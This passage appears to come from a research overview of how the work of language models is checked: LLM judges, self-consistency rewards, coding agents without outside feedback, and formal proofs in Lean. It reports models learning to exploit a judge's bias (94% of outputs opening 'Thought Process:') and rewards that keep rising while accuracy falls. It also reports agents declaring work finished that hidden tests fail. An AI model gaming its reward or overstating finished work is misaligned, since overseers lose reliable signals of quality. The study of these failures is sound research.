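Using a fixed copy as the judge brought no improvement but also no collapse, which supports the explanation that training the judge along with the writer causes the damage. The safeguards prevented the collapse over 100 steps and raised scores by 3.1 points. This is indirect evidence of better checking, because the scores measure the responses rather than the verdicts. The separate judges did much better, but they were also larger models.

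A model can also learn to exploit a separate judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a judge that tended to approve answers with certain stock openings. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:".

The survey also covers training that treats the majority answer among a model's own attempts as correct. In one such run, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, supplying correct answers from outside the model for 20% of the problems prevented this kind of failure when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose at random.

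### Information from running the work

Running a program can reveal things that a judge might not infer from reading it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the best of many candidate programs, using a learned judge and running the programs. With only one candidate, and so no selection, the average true score is 0.079. With 2,048 candidates, the programs selected by running them average 0.831, while those the judge selects average 0.104.

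The learned judge picked better programs as the pool grew to about 512 candidates, then worse ones, even though its scores for them kept rising. A larger pool is more likely to contain a bad program that the judge overrates. Adding candidates can therefore make a flawed check less useful, as can training against it.

### What one outside message adds

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested whether coding agents can manage without outside checks. They built 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests grade the work after every request, but the agent does not see the results.

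Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed an average of 95% of requests when they took them one at a time. When they worked through whole chains of requests on their own, their final code passed all the hidden tests in only 51% of cases. The agents usually submitted work after their own tests had passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a hidden mistake.

The researchers then repeated the chains, except that after each failed request they told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Average completion rose to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. The message did not identify the error, yet the agents repaired 28–60% of newly failing tests after receiving it, compared with 8–30% without it.

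Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help, so the gain did not come from having another attempt. More information did help, since naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. But with the repairs, the share of chains in which the agent broke a working feature also rose by 3 to 9 points.

The message came from hidden tests, so it was almost never a false alarm. To test how much false alarms mattered, Cuadron and Gupta rejected some correct submissions at random. Rejecting one in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half removed most of the message's benefit. The work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs.

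#### Why another agent could not supply the message

Cuadron and Gupta also asked each of the ten models to review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart that the same model had written for the same request. Models sometimes reviewed their own work, but they were not told who had written it.

The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Half of the implementations were wrong, so the average hit rate was only about 6 points higher than the false-alarm rate. Seven of the models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

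This is a direct measurement on real agent errors. The task was hard because an agent had already submitted each wrong version as finished, so the errors its own tests could expose were probably gone. An extra reviewer without new information has the same difficulty, and starting a fresh session did not clearly help in Song's experiment either. A separate tester can get some new information by running the program on cases the author did not try, as in the coder–tester pairs.

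In the experiment with the outside message, Cuadron and Gupta measured completed chains rather than improvement in self-checking. The agents did better because someone told them when to look for errors, not because they had become better at finding errors unaided.

### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof checker approves work without relying on a model's judgment. It is a small program, such as the core of the Lean system, that takes a precise statement about a piece of code and a proof of that statement, then checks that every step of the proof follows fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because it does not matter if they write nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

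The approval covers only the stated property, however. This Lean code contains the mistake from the car-rental example, where the number of days should be `last - first + 1`:

```lean
def rentalDays (first last : Int) : Int :=
  last - first

theorem one_day_later (first last : Int) :
    rentalDays first (last + 1) = rentalDays first last + 1 := by
  unfold rentalDays
  omega
```

The theorem states that returning the car a day later adds one day, which holds even for the faulty function, so Lean accepts the proof. A theorem stating that a car returned on the day of rental counts as one day would expose the mistake, because it can't be proved for this function.

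Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and, while doing so, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. This is direct evidence that the work caught real errors, but it doesn't show what share of errors it caught.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs used for fuzzing, which tests libraries by feeding them large numbers of varied inputs. Fuzzing can try only some of the possible inputs, while the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. They show that each program will finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, assuming a particular model of the processor and operating system. They don't rule out a library returning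 the wrong result without crashing.

Translating the intended task into a formal statement can also introduce mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five collections of formal problems. Some statements were vacuous (provable without solving the intended problem), and others were impossible to prove. In another system, a language model translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them. The proof checker could enforce the rules of logic but could not check whether the translation was faithful, and only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right.
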